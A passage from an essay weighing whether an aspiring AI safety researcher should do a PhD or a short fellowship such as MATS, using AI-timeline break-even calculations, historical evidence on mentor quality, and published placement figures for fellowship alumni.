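Lawsen also doubts that research becomes worthless when AGI arrives, especially under the definitions that forecasting sites use. If some research stays useful, the break-even ratio falls, because the student's training keeps some of its value even if AGI arrives early.

### A more crowded field

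Todd objected mainly that Lawsen's calculation gave a year of work the same value whenever it happened. He thought that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year in 2023, and that if timelines were short it would still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger came. Someone who helped build the community a year earlier would then add 10–20% more. He estimated that an extra year of labour now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one at the end of ten years. He expected serial dependencies to have a similar effect on research, because 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for ten.

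If the value of a year's work falls by a constant percentage each year, the effect on the break-even ratio is the same as that of a higher chance of AI arriving each year. With 4.5 extra years of training and a ten-year median, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.1 if each year's work is worth 10% more than the next year's, and to 3.1 if it is worth 20% more. The ratio therefore depends heavily on a rate that nobody has measured well.

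Lawsen replied that a PhD removes a person's most junior years of work and leaves the later, better ones. Someone working just before AGI would also have a much clearer picture of it. And if a field grows mostly by adding juniors who need direction, a research lead may become more valuable as it grows. That last reply matters a lot to this student because becoming a lead is a main reason to do the PhD, but it doesn't help her much if she graduates as another contributor.

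Combining several of these effects gives less extreme results than Todd's figures alone. Suppose the student does research at half the fellow's pace during the PhD, the fellow improves by 10% a year until the student graduates, and growth makes everyone's work 10% less valuable each year. At graduation, the student must then be about 1.4 times as productive as the fellow is by then if the median timeline is ten years, and about 1.7 times if it is five.

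Crowding can also change which future a person should prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes this argument in reply to Ord. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to that total. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work will matter more.

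Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were that AI was about a fifth as likely to come within 20 years as in the 50 years after that, but that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. With a small adjustment for nearsightedness, extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. Individual estimates also varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 times as much work on the later problem.

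If the 20-year case in the example gets ten times as much work as the 2-year case, each productive year in it counts for a tenth as much, and the break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.3.

*Timelines to what?* (Trevor Levin, 2026) includes an example from policy careers that shows how much this kind of weighting can matter. Levin imagines a master's degree that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the graduate gets five years at 1.4 times the usual output, which equals seven years without the degree. Levin then replaces the single date with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With those weights, the degree is worth doing, because the graduate needs to be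 only 1.33 times as effective to break even, and the degree makes her 1.4 times as effective.

But Levin thinks one person can do more if AI comes early, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be clearer which companies and politicians matter. He multiplied the weight before 2029 by three and divided the weight after 2036 by three. This raised the required ratio to 2, and the degree was no longer worth it. He took the multipliers from a 2024 staff survey at Coefficient Giving, a large funder. The survey had asked a slightly different question, and he says the multipliers may be completely wrong.

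Others doubt that one person can do more if AI comes early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that if AI research becomes automated soon, the safety community probably won't have spent most of its money well beforehand. It would also have little time to use AI systems for safety work before superintelligence arrives. Ord thinks AI safety's present neglect does make direct work now more valuable, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses in the essay for Forethought that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they consider timelines, because best options are often several times better than the second best.

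### Planning for one scenario or for all of them

In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggests a way to choose without these formulas. Kidd asks people to estimate the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of it, and how much that plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.) Kidd had seen many newcomers adopt short timelines and immediately drop everything for projects that might produce results quickly, although many of them didn't yet have the skills to contribute much.

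The exercise is useful because it makes people admit when a plan would achieve almost nothing on the timeline they believe in. But it is a flawed way to choose between plans, because it counts each plan's value only in the scenario that plan was designed for.

In the example with 2 or 20 years, suppose that only the last year counts and a PhD makes the student 1.5 times as productive. The fellowship is the best plan for the short case and scores 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. The PhD is the best plan for the long case and scores 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75. Under Kidd's rule, she should do the PhD. But the fellowship would also produce something in the long case, so its full expected value is 0.5 + 0.5, or 1. The PhD would produce nothing in the short case, so its expected value stays at 0.75, and she should take the fellowship.

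The result also depends on how she divides the future into cases. If she splits the long case into arrival after 19 years and after 21, with a 25% chance each, the PhD scores only 0.375 for either date, and under the rule she would now choose the fellowship, even though nothing about the world or her abilities has changed. Kidd says that people can use more dates, and one commenter asked why anyone should use those three. If she instead adds up what each plan achieves across all the dates, splitting one of them doesn't affect the answer.

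Kidd wrote the post in 30 minutes and doesn't mean the rule strictly. He put the "~" in the title because he suggests blending the plans, particularly for people who would hate to achieve nothing in one of the scenarios. He also asks readers to think about what would happen if everyone followed the advice. One commenter answered that if everyone did PhDs, the field would produce less research in the meantime, though the students would also publish papers that might attract other academics.

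Several commenters thought the inputs were more likely to be wrong than the rule. One thought people overestimate how many years they need before they can contribute, since a few newcomers, mostly with a background in machine learning, had done useful work within their first year. Another had heard many people say they were doing a PhD because they would have no impact if timelines were short, and suspected these people had overlooked work in governance and outreach.

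Another objection also applies to adding up the scenarios, at least if she fixes her plan at the start. One commenter pointed out that the plan a person follows affects how much she learns about her own estimates. Someone certain of when AGI will arrive has no reason to look for evidence about timelines, or to test whether she is good at research that would matter only if AGI arrived at another time. Revisiting the plan often, as Kidd recommends, doesn't help much if the plan produces no new evidence. Another commenter suggested comparing strategies with several stages, such as doing one thing until 2027 and changing course if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

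The most useful evidence for the student is probably about herself. The break-even ratio might be 1.3 or 2.5 depending on whose forecast she trusts, and she is unlikely to work out which forecast is right. She also doesn't know how a PhD would affect her productivity, but she can learn something about that fairly easily. Twelve weeks of research with a good mentor next summer would give her some idea of whether she is good at research, and she could still start the PhD in the autumn.

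## Does a PhD produce better research leads than faster routes?

If the student's median for transformative AI is ten years away, a PhD has to make her about 1.4 times as productive as a fellowship would. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does. Most people who argue about this generalise from their own PhD, good or bad, and the best causal evidence comes from mathematicians in 1930s Germany. Both the arguments and the evidence suggest that who mentors her matters more than whether the training ends in a degree.

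### Gleave's case for the PhD

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who enjoyed his own PhD at Berkeley, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a PhD is the best training for most people who want to become research leads. He doesn't think it is the best preparation for most roles. He recommends that someone who wants to be a very strong contributor join a great team as a research engineer, because people learn to build and run experiments faster there.

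Gleave thinks it typically takes around five years to get good at generating and judging research ideas. Testing one idea can take six months, so someone working alone learns whether an idea was good only about twice a year. An experienced mentor can often see immediately whether it is promising, and explain why. A student who brings her adviser a new idea every week therefore gets feedback roughly 250 times in five years instead of 10. The adviser is only guessing, so each judgment is less informative than a finished experiment. But the student can also learn to predict what other professors, postdocs and older students would think of an idea. Gleave says the student will probably end up disagreeing with many of them, including her adviser, and that by then she is on her way to being a lead.

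A PhD student also gets to choose her own questions. Gleave thinks a student with a hands-off adviser and three to five years of funding has time to try at least two ambitious agendas. Companies often set research agendas from the top, so an engineer there gets little practice at this. He has a similar worry about safety non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR, whose staff are often too junior to mentor well. Independent researchers can work on what they want but usually have no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week.

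Even in a PhD, the freedom comes gradually. Gleave suggests that students spend the first year or two on other people's ideas, which don't have to be about safety, while keeping a list of their own and writing up the best as proposals of a page or two.

Gleave admits that PhDs have serious weaknesses. Students learn to predict whether a project will work, but they learn very little about judging whether the result would matter for safety, and usually have to pick that up elsewhere, such as at workshops or in internships. He also thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Becoming a lead takes about five years, so he finds the path unattractive for anyone who thinks transformative AI is likely within that time. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's November forecast could therefore agree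 with everything Gleave says about training and still not do a PhD.

The argument about feedback is strongest against independent research, which Gleave thought too many would-be leads were choosing, and weaker against fellowships. A MATS fellow also meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. If the meetings stayed weekly through a 12-month extension, she would have about 60 of them. The feedback could continue if she then got a job under a good research lead. A PhD would still give her more practice at choosing questions, unless her new boss also let her choose her own.

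### The case for learning on the job

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes a much lonelier kind of training. It was written by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and is less sure that the advice applies elsewhere. A student might see her supervisor once a week, and the supervisor might not be an expert in her area. She spends months or years on a project, often alone, and finds out much later whether anyone will publish or use it. At a company or non-profit, she would usually have more check-ins with her manager and a team to learn from. She would also hear about urgent safety problems as they came up, while academics often have to guess what the problems are and can spend years on the wrong one.

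Gleave and this writer both describe roughly one conversation a week with a mentor. Gleave thinks that is very valuable when the mentor is good, while the writer thinks it offers little when the mentor is distracted or works on something else.

The writer also thinks machine learning employers care little about degrees. For example, the people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees. These two examples show that a lead doesn't need a PhD, but not how often people succeed without one. Degrees matter more in governance, and anyone who wants to become a professor needs a PhD.

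But the same essay also contains some good arguments for doing a PhD. If a safety organisation turns the student down, it will hire someone else who cares about safety, whereas her PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject, so taking it adds a safety researcher to the field. The writer also thinks a PhD builds research taste, because students can have ideas, watch them fail and slowly get better at judging them. But the writer thinks a great mentor matters more for learning than the type of institution, so the essay disagrees with Gleave less than the two titles suggest.

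People who favour fast routes sometimes add that newcomers can contribute within a year. The claim is plausible, but it is about contributors rather than research leads, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, like the comment on Ryan Kidd's post.

### Personal fit

Lawsen takes a third view. He thinks how well a particular PhD suits a particular person usually matters more than timelines. He notes that PhDs differ in how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how closely the research group works together, and how many classes are required, and that people want different things from them. He thinks many people shouldn't do a PhD whatever the AI timelines, and that starting one looks like a mistake for anyone who hasn't checked whether they could go straight into the job they want.

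Part of Tristan Cook's objection in the comments was that the ideal number of people in the community doing PhDs had probably fallen, even after allowing for personal fit, because most estimates of AGI timelines had shortened in the previous few years. Lawsen replied that he probably thought this number had changed less than Cook did. He disagreed more with first deciding what fraction of the community should do what, which he thinks is usually a poor way to allocate talent.

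Cook's point also applies to one person deciding without a central plan. Suppose a student has found an excellent adviser, so a PhD would make her twice as productive. That is more than enough if her median timeline is ten years, because she needs to become only 1.4 times as productive. It isn't enough if her median is three years, because she then needs to become 2.8 times as productive. She has to compare the gain she expects from a PhD, which depends on fit, with the gain she needs, which depends on timelines. Lawsen is still right that someone who would be miserable in a PhD can skip this calculation.

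### Leaving early

Applicants can't easily tell how well a PhD will suit them before they start, so it matters whether they can leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that even applicants with doubts should apply, since an application takes a few days to a few weeks of work and costs about $80 per university. An applicant with an offer can wait until September to decide, though the post recommends being open with the adviser about this.

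A student can leave a PhD after starting, but it isn't easy. The former student in Germany had planned to reconsider the PhD at some point, and by then was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work would have an impact. Quitting turned out very well. They also know PhD students who should quit but don't, partly because it feels like failing or letting people down. So the option to quit is probably worth less in practice than in a calculation where students always leave at the right moment.

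Besides making things harder for later safety-minded applicants, she might lose a reference from an adviser who had spent two years teaching her and paying her from a grant.

Some students leave without having planned to. There don't seem to be good recent figures on how many machine learning students finish. Subject is only one of several things that affect completion, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *PhD completion and attrition* (2022), so an average for computer science wouldn't tell her much about her own chances.

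Her chance of finishing can change the answer, though. Suppose a PhD doubles a graduate's productivity, but half of students leave after two years and then do no better than a former fellow. Assume also, as in the simplest version of the break-even calculation, that nobody does useful research during the PhD. If her median is ten years, starting a PhD is worth about 1.2 times as much as the fellowship on average, compared with 1.5 times if she were sure to finish. If her median is five years, the risk of dropping out lowers the PhD's average value from about 1.1 times the fellowship's to about 0.9 times, which makes the fellowship the better choice.

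### Selection or training?

Gleave's impression is that most research leads at the big AI companies have PhDs. Nobody seems to have published a proper count for safety research. Some old, informal staff counts exist, but they include contributors as well as leads. When an Anthropic employee checked the backgrounds of 24 technical staff there, 12 had PhDs. In another count, only one in eight of Redwood's research staff had started a PhD.

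Even a better count would be weak evidence about whether a PhD produces better research leads, because universities choose their PhD students carefully and many of those people would have done well anywhere. Also, MATS has existed only since late 2021, so most of today's senior researchers trained before such fellowships existed.

Of the 12 people with PhDs in the Anthropic figures, nine had them in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. The figures don't show whether a physics PhD teaches research skills that carry over to language models or whether people who can get one are very capable to begin with.

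Gleave knows about this problem. One critic told him that many PhDs teach bad methods and deliberately obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave answered that he had seen plenty of people become fine researchers under flawed advisers, but that much of this might be due to the admissions process. He was more confident that a PhD instills habits such as comparing results with a baseline, repeating experiments with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor. A good fellowship could probably teach them too.

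### What happened when the professors were gone

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) helps separate training from selection by studying students who lost good professors for reasons unrelated to the students themselves. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors. The professors they lost had produced 47% of the field's research, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

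Waldinger had data on all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Of the students from the top ten departments, 25% later became full professors, against 12% of the rest, but the top departments also attracted the best students. Waldinger therefore looked at how students' results changed within each department after the dismissals, and compared departments that had lost professors with those that hadn't. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations.

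| Outcome | Average student | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each of these is an improvement of a little over half, about as much as the student stands to gain from an entire PhD if her median is ten years. Citations aren't the same as useful safety research, but if the effect is even roughly similar today, choosing between a strong department and an average one could matter as much to her as choosing between a PhD and a fellowship.

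The disruption caused by the dismissals could also have hurt students by itself. But some departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, which raised the average quality of the faculty there. Waldinger's estimate includes those departments, so it is less likely to reflect only the disruption.

The individual supervisor seems to have mattered as well. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the students whose careers suffered most had worked under highly cited professors. In a follow-up, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of the local department had no effect on professors' own output, which depended more on their co-authors. He concluded that surroundings matter much more for young researchers, who don't yet have a network outside their own university.

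This is good evidence for Gleave's claim that mentors make a big difference, but it isn't evidence that a PhD is better than a fellowship, because everyone in the data finished a PhD. If young people need strong researchers nearby, a fellowship in a Berkeley office full of them could provide that too, at least while the fellowship lasts. Mathematics in the 1930s also needed little equipment, so a student's access to computing power could matter more today than anything Waldinger could measure.

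### What has changed by 2026

Gleave recommended universities partly because some of the best AI researchers taught there. More of them have since left, continuing an older trend. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 211 AI professors leaving North American universities between 2004 and 2018, mostly from the top departments. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

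Pay is one reason AI researchers leave universities for industry. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, 68% of whom worked in industry by 2019. Between 2001 and 2019, earnings for the top 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Average academic salaries fell after adjusting for inflation. Researchers who moved to industry permanently published 65% fewer papers a year, so students outside those companies have less of their work to read.

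Professors' departures for AI companies have sped up this year, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarizes reporting by The Information in Chinese. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli left for Anthropic. Some of the moves are into safety work. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is going to OpenAI's safety division. When the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

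The causes are entirely different from those of 1933, but students are again losing some of their best potential teachers. The German dismissals were much more sudden, so Waldinger's figures can't be used to estimate how much today's students lose. This time the professors are also still available as mentors, though not always at universities. For example, researchers at Anthropic supervise the company's own fellows. Good mentorship is therefore a weaker reason to do a PhD than when Gleave made the argument, and a stronger reason to do a fellowship.

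Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that some engineering professors and department chairs worried that universities were losing the people who train the next generation, while others saw academia as a thriving part of the AI boom. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs went into industry and about 42% stayed in academia. By 2022, the figures were 71% and 20%, according to 爱范儿.

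Computing power is the other big problem. Academic labs built about 65% of large machine learning models on their own in the early 2010s, but under 10% in the 2020s. The former PhD student in Germany regularly gave up on experiments for lack of computing power, yet called the problem only a "medium-sized deal" overall. Students can still do good interpretability research on small models, build benchmarks, try to make models misbehave, or fine-tune existing ones fairly cheaply, but they usually can't study the internals of the newest models. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) adds that company researchers use models months ahead of any available to the public.

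University budgets make this hard to fix. They depend on teaching income and research grants, and few universities can match what companies spend on hardware and salaries. A student with a funded offer may barely notice a tight budget at first, but she will if her adviser can't pay for her experiments. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises against doing a PhD without funding.

The skills students practise during a PhD are changing too. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) looked for AI-generated text in nearly all American dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They found none before 2023, but 29% of dissertations filed in 2026 contained some. It was more common at lower-ranked programmes. They worry that students are skipping part of the work that builds expertise. But they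 measured only writing, and a student who lets AI draft her chapters may still be choosing her own experiments and learning from them.

Before accepting an offer, the student has good reason to ask how long her adviser expects to stay. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on academic leave at AI companies to remain there, and says he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources himself. If her adviser leaves in 2029, she could be halfway through her thesis without the mentorship that was her main reason for going.

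## What do short fellowships produce?

Fellowships are so short that a mentor is unlikely to change jobs during one. Most people who finish one of the better-known programmes seem to stay in AI safety, and the figure usually given is about 80%. But no large programme has published a comparison with similar people who didn't get a place, and there is even less evidence on how many former fellows now lead research.

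### Where fellows go

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes have. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine programmes, using their alumni's LinkedIn profiles. Anthropic reports how many of its fellows it later hired.

| Source | People covered | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 46% | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% doing independent alignment research |
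| MATS announcement, 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Not given | 80% working on AI safety or security, 10% co-founders of active start-ups |
| MATS survey, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni | Not given | About 64% had published since MATS |
| Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Only people who listed a fellowship | About 80% in AI safety |
| Anthropic | Fellows from past cohorts | Not a survey | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time, over 65% published |

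MATS now defines its 80% figure for alumni working in AI safety more loosely than it did in 2025. It applies the newer figure to alumni in general, and its 10% figure for founders now includes people who founded research teams as well as organisations. "Working in AI safety" can also mean different things. In the 2024 survey, more than a third of the people doing alignment work were doing it independently, without a job or an internship.

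When a commenter asked Clay how he had defined working in AI safety for his 80% figure, he said he'd had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". The profiles included people who were still in a fellowship, and he may have counted them as working in the field. Someone who left AI safety for banking may also be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay found it reassuring that MATS had a similar figure, but both figures are loosely defined and could both be wrong.

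Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable because people list fellowships by name. About 11% did another fellowship after the one he was studying. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a Cambridge programme. He thought this was inefficient, since none of the nine fellowships is meant to be a stepping stone to another. One commenter replied that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, while others need three.

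Anthropic's hiring figure is the most reliable of these, since the company knows whom it employs. It hired more than 40% of fellows from the first cohort, and that share has fallen slightly as the programme has grown. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers.

### The 2025 survey of MATS alumni

The 123 replies from 2025 appear in MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses are unsigned, but they use MATS's internal application data and recommend changes to its next selection round, so the writer presumably worked for MATS. MATS had about 450 alumni when it ran the survey, so if it contacted all of them, roughly 27% replied. According to MATS (2026), engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results should be treated as an upper bound.

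The survey's employment figures are inconsistent. The table of results by cohort covers 106 people, and its percentages imply that about 101 of them work at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could count as both. But the written summary beside the table gives the AI safety share as 50–80% or more, and Clay found that most alumni still in the field work at non-profits. It seems safest to ignore the table's figures for both categories.

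The publication figures look more reliable. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a separate tracker of alumni papers, so its figures don't depend on who answered a survey. Of the 295 people it lists from the winter 2023–24 to summer 2025 cohorts, 203 (69%) had published at least once, close to the survey's 64%. Papers take time, and only 12 of the 87 fellows from the following cohort had published one after about six months.

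In the tracker, fellows who received funded extensions also appear more likely to have published. MATS seems to number extensions separately, as 6.1 after 6.0, for example. Of the people listed under extensions, 75% had published, compared with 59% of those who did only the main programme. The extra months to write may explain only part of the gap, because MATS gives extensions to fellows with strong projects.

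Alumni also said how MATS had helped them: 32 chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. AI safety gains if a fellowship teaches a student to do better experiments, but if it mainly gives her a better résumé, she may just get a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had.

### Would they have got there anyway?

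Fellowships pick people who were already likely to do well. Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS accepted 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. The break-even calculation assumed that the student would get a place, which these acceptance rates suggest is not a safe assumption.

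Many fellows have also had years of training before they arrive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd said the median MATS fellow is 27 and about 15% already have a PhD, although about 20% don't have a bachelor's degree. He said people with research experience do much better at MATS on average, and that staying in academia to get a PhD is a strong option for many newcomers. Some of the apparent success of short fellowships may therefore come from the training fellows had beforehand.

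Many fellows were probably committed to the field too. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have done MATS without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research without help. A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving also shows that many people had chosen the field before they reached a fellowship. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that, of 329 respondents working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 82 named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers and 6 named MATS. MATS was very new in the years the survey mainly covered, so the low number doesn't show that it failed.

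Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 talent programmes publish about their results. None had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected, and only two gave a response rate for their alumni surveys. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in advertising. LASR Labs, for example, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but has published no report on its results.

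She also points out that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person wouldn't have got there without the programme and the employer couldn't have filled the job with someone equally good. Programmes ask their alumni about the first condition. Testing the second would mean asking employers what they would have done if that candidate hadn't applied, and none of the 17 has published anything on this.

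Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't expect that all of them would have failed without it. That is a reasonable aim when time is short. But in the 2024 survey, only 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are the alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

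### The comparison that would help

The best available comparison is between fellows and applicants who only just missed a place. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cut-off score with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so if more of the first group are working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Programmes already have the scores, and a researcher could find most people's current jobs on LinkedIn.

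MATS could try a rough version of this comparison with its summer 2026 cohort, for which it put about 63 people on a waiting list. Its selection seems noisy enough for the comparison to be fair. In three recent cohorts, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and scores on a coding test used in admissions didn't predict those ratings at all. The predictions were weak partly because MATS had already turned down the least promising applicants. Even so, the last person to get an offer was probably not much better than the first person on the waiting list. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives a personal example: OpenAI twice rejected its author for an internship without an interview, and the author later worked at Redwood Research.

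One cohort would be too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose 80% of 120 people with offers and 60% of 63 people on the waiting list were working in AI safety 18 months later. A study would have about an 80% chance of detecting that gap. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, it would need about four such cohorts.

Rejected applicants may also get into a fellowship later. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Someone who narrowly misses MATS in June might do Astra in the autumn or get into MATS the next year. The comparison would then measure the effect of getting an offer the first time, which is probably smaller than the effect of doing a fellowship at all.

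A commenter who selects people for ML4Good, another training programme, raised a different problem. In a group of 15, he expects the best three often to have more impact than the other twelve combined, and he says the best three are never close to the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may make the most difference to those near the cut-off. She may well be right about who enters the field. But a near-miss study would never detect the benefit if a fellowship got an exceptional researcher started a year earlier.

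Another commenter suggested a lottery among the strongest applicants. Kidd objected that deliberately selecting worse fellows would do the field too much harm, and that mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. Neither objection applies to looking up past applicants. ML4Good said it would aim to publish a comparison for its next cohort. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, so some funders may know more than the public.

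None of this would fully answer the student's question. A near-miss study compares fellows with rejected applicants, who might take a job, do another fellowship or start a doctorate. To choose between a fellowship and a PhD, she would want to know what happened to people who had offers from both. Finding out which of them became research leads would take at least five years.

### How quickly fellows become senior

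Nobody seems to have published a count of how many former fellows now lead teams or supervise others, or how long it took them. The closest figure is that 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or team, of which MATS lists more than 30. Most founders of research organisations probably help set the research agenda, but some mainly run the business. The figure also leaves out alumni who have become leads at existing organisations.

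Kidd says that MATS's most important results, including new organisations and leading roles, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. This is hard to compare with the five years Adam Gleave thinks it takes to become good at generating and judging ideas, because Kidd was describing the best outcomes, and the people behind them may have started learning long before MATS.

Marius Hobbhahn is the best-known case. He did MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was building tests for AI systems that deceive their developers, and founded Apollo Research to build them. He says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. But he also had slow training before the fellowship. He started university in 2015, took a master's in machine learning, and paused a PhD to join MATS. He founded Apollo about eight years after starting university.

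Neel Nanda took a faster route, although not through a fellowship. He finished his undergraduate degree in 2020, spent a year on three AI safety internships, then joined Anthropic and worked under Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. He is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and runs a stream at MATS. His career is evidence that someone can become a research lead without a PhD within about six years of finishing a first degree. Kidd agrees that Nanda is a prodigy and says that MATS's main job with such people is to get out of their way.

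Adam Kaufman is a more ordinary example of a good result, and he became a useful contributor very quickly. He did MATS at Redwood as a student, liked it so much that he took time off from his degree, and has worked at Redwood since.

MATS's own description of its results fits these cases. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* expresses great confidence that MATS is getting better at finding, training and placing researchers, "predominantly as 'Iterators'" (strong experimentalists). The share of fellows who look like connectors (people who open up new lines of work) seems to have fallen, but their number has probably risen because the cohorts are bigger.

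There is decent evidence that fellowships get people into research jobs, but very little that they turn them into research leads. The missing evidence matters less if the student mainly wants to be doing useful experiments by 2028. If she wants to set a research agenda, she would be relying on a few striking careers, just as defenders of the PhD rely on the number of senior people who happen to have one.

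### Is three months long enough?

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They valued fellowships highly as a source of new staff, because they learn much more from a mentor who has worked with someone than from a CV. But they said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. In twelve weeks, a fellow can finish a project her mentor suggested without having to choose the next one.

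Extensions are the main answer to this. A fellow who gets another 6 or 12 months has time to finish a first project, pick a second and find out whether it was a good choice. Her mentor can also see how much help she needs. MATS has scheduled its autumn 2026 main programme for ten weeks instead of twelve, as part of a move to three cohorts a year, so an employer who wants evidence of independence will have to rely even more on the extension.

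Other employers asked for an even shorter four-week work trial, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Such a trial would produce less research, but employers could quickly see whether someone worked well in their organisation. It would suit employers hiring contributors better than those looking for a future lead, who would learn little about whether a candidate has good ideas of her own.

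Employers also wanted mentors to evaluate each fellow on a standard form, with separate marks for research taste, speed, communication and independence. This may help less than they hope, because mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly rise and fall together in MATS's existing data, with a single factor explaining 60–70% of the variation. A mentor who is impressed with a fellow tends to give her high marks for everything, so a high mark for independence may just mean that the mentor liked her work.

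### More fellows than jobs

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. If 80% of those graduates stayed, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double the field.

That seems unlikely. Some of these fellows are part-time, some will go back to a degree, and anyone who does two fellowships in a year may be counted twice. But many will be looking for work. Nobody publishes a good count of vacancies. Kidd says Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling each year and FAR.AI doubling. If the whole field doubled from McAleese's figure in a year, it would create about 1,100 jobs, enough for roughly half of the fellows even if employers hired nobody else.

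The 80% figures mostly describe people who took part when the programmes were fewer and smaller, and several hundred of them came from MATS. Żurek thinks the true share across all the fellowships that lead directly to jobs is unlikely to be much above 80%, and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. The student should therefore look for placement figures from the last year or two for the programme she is considering, and ask how many people they cover.

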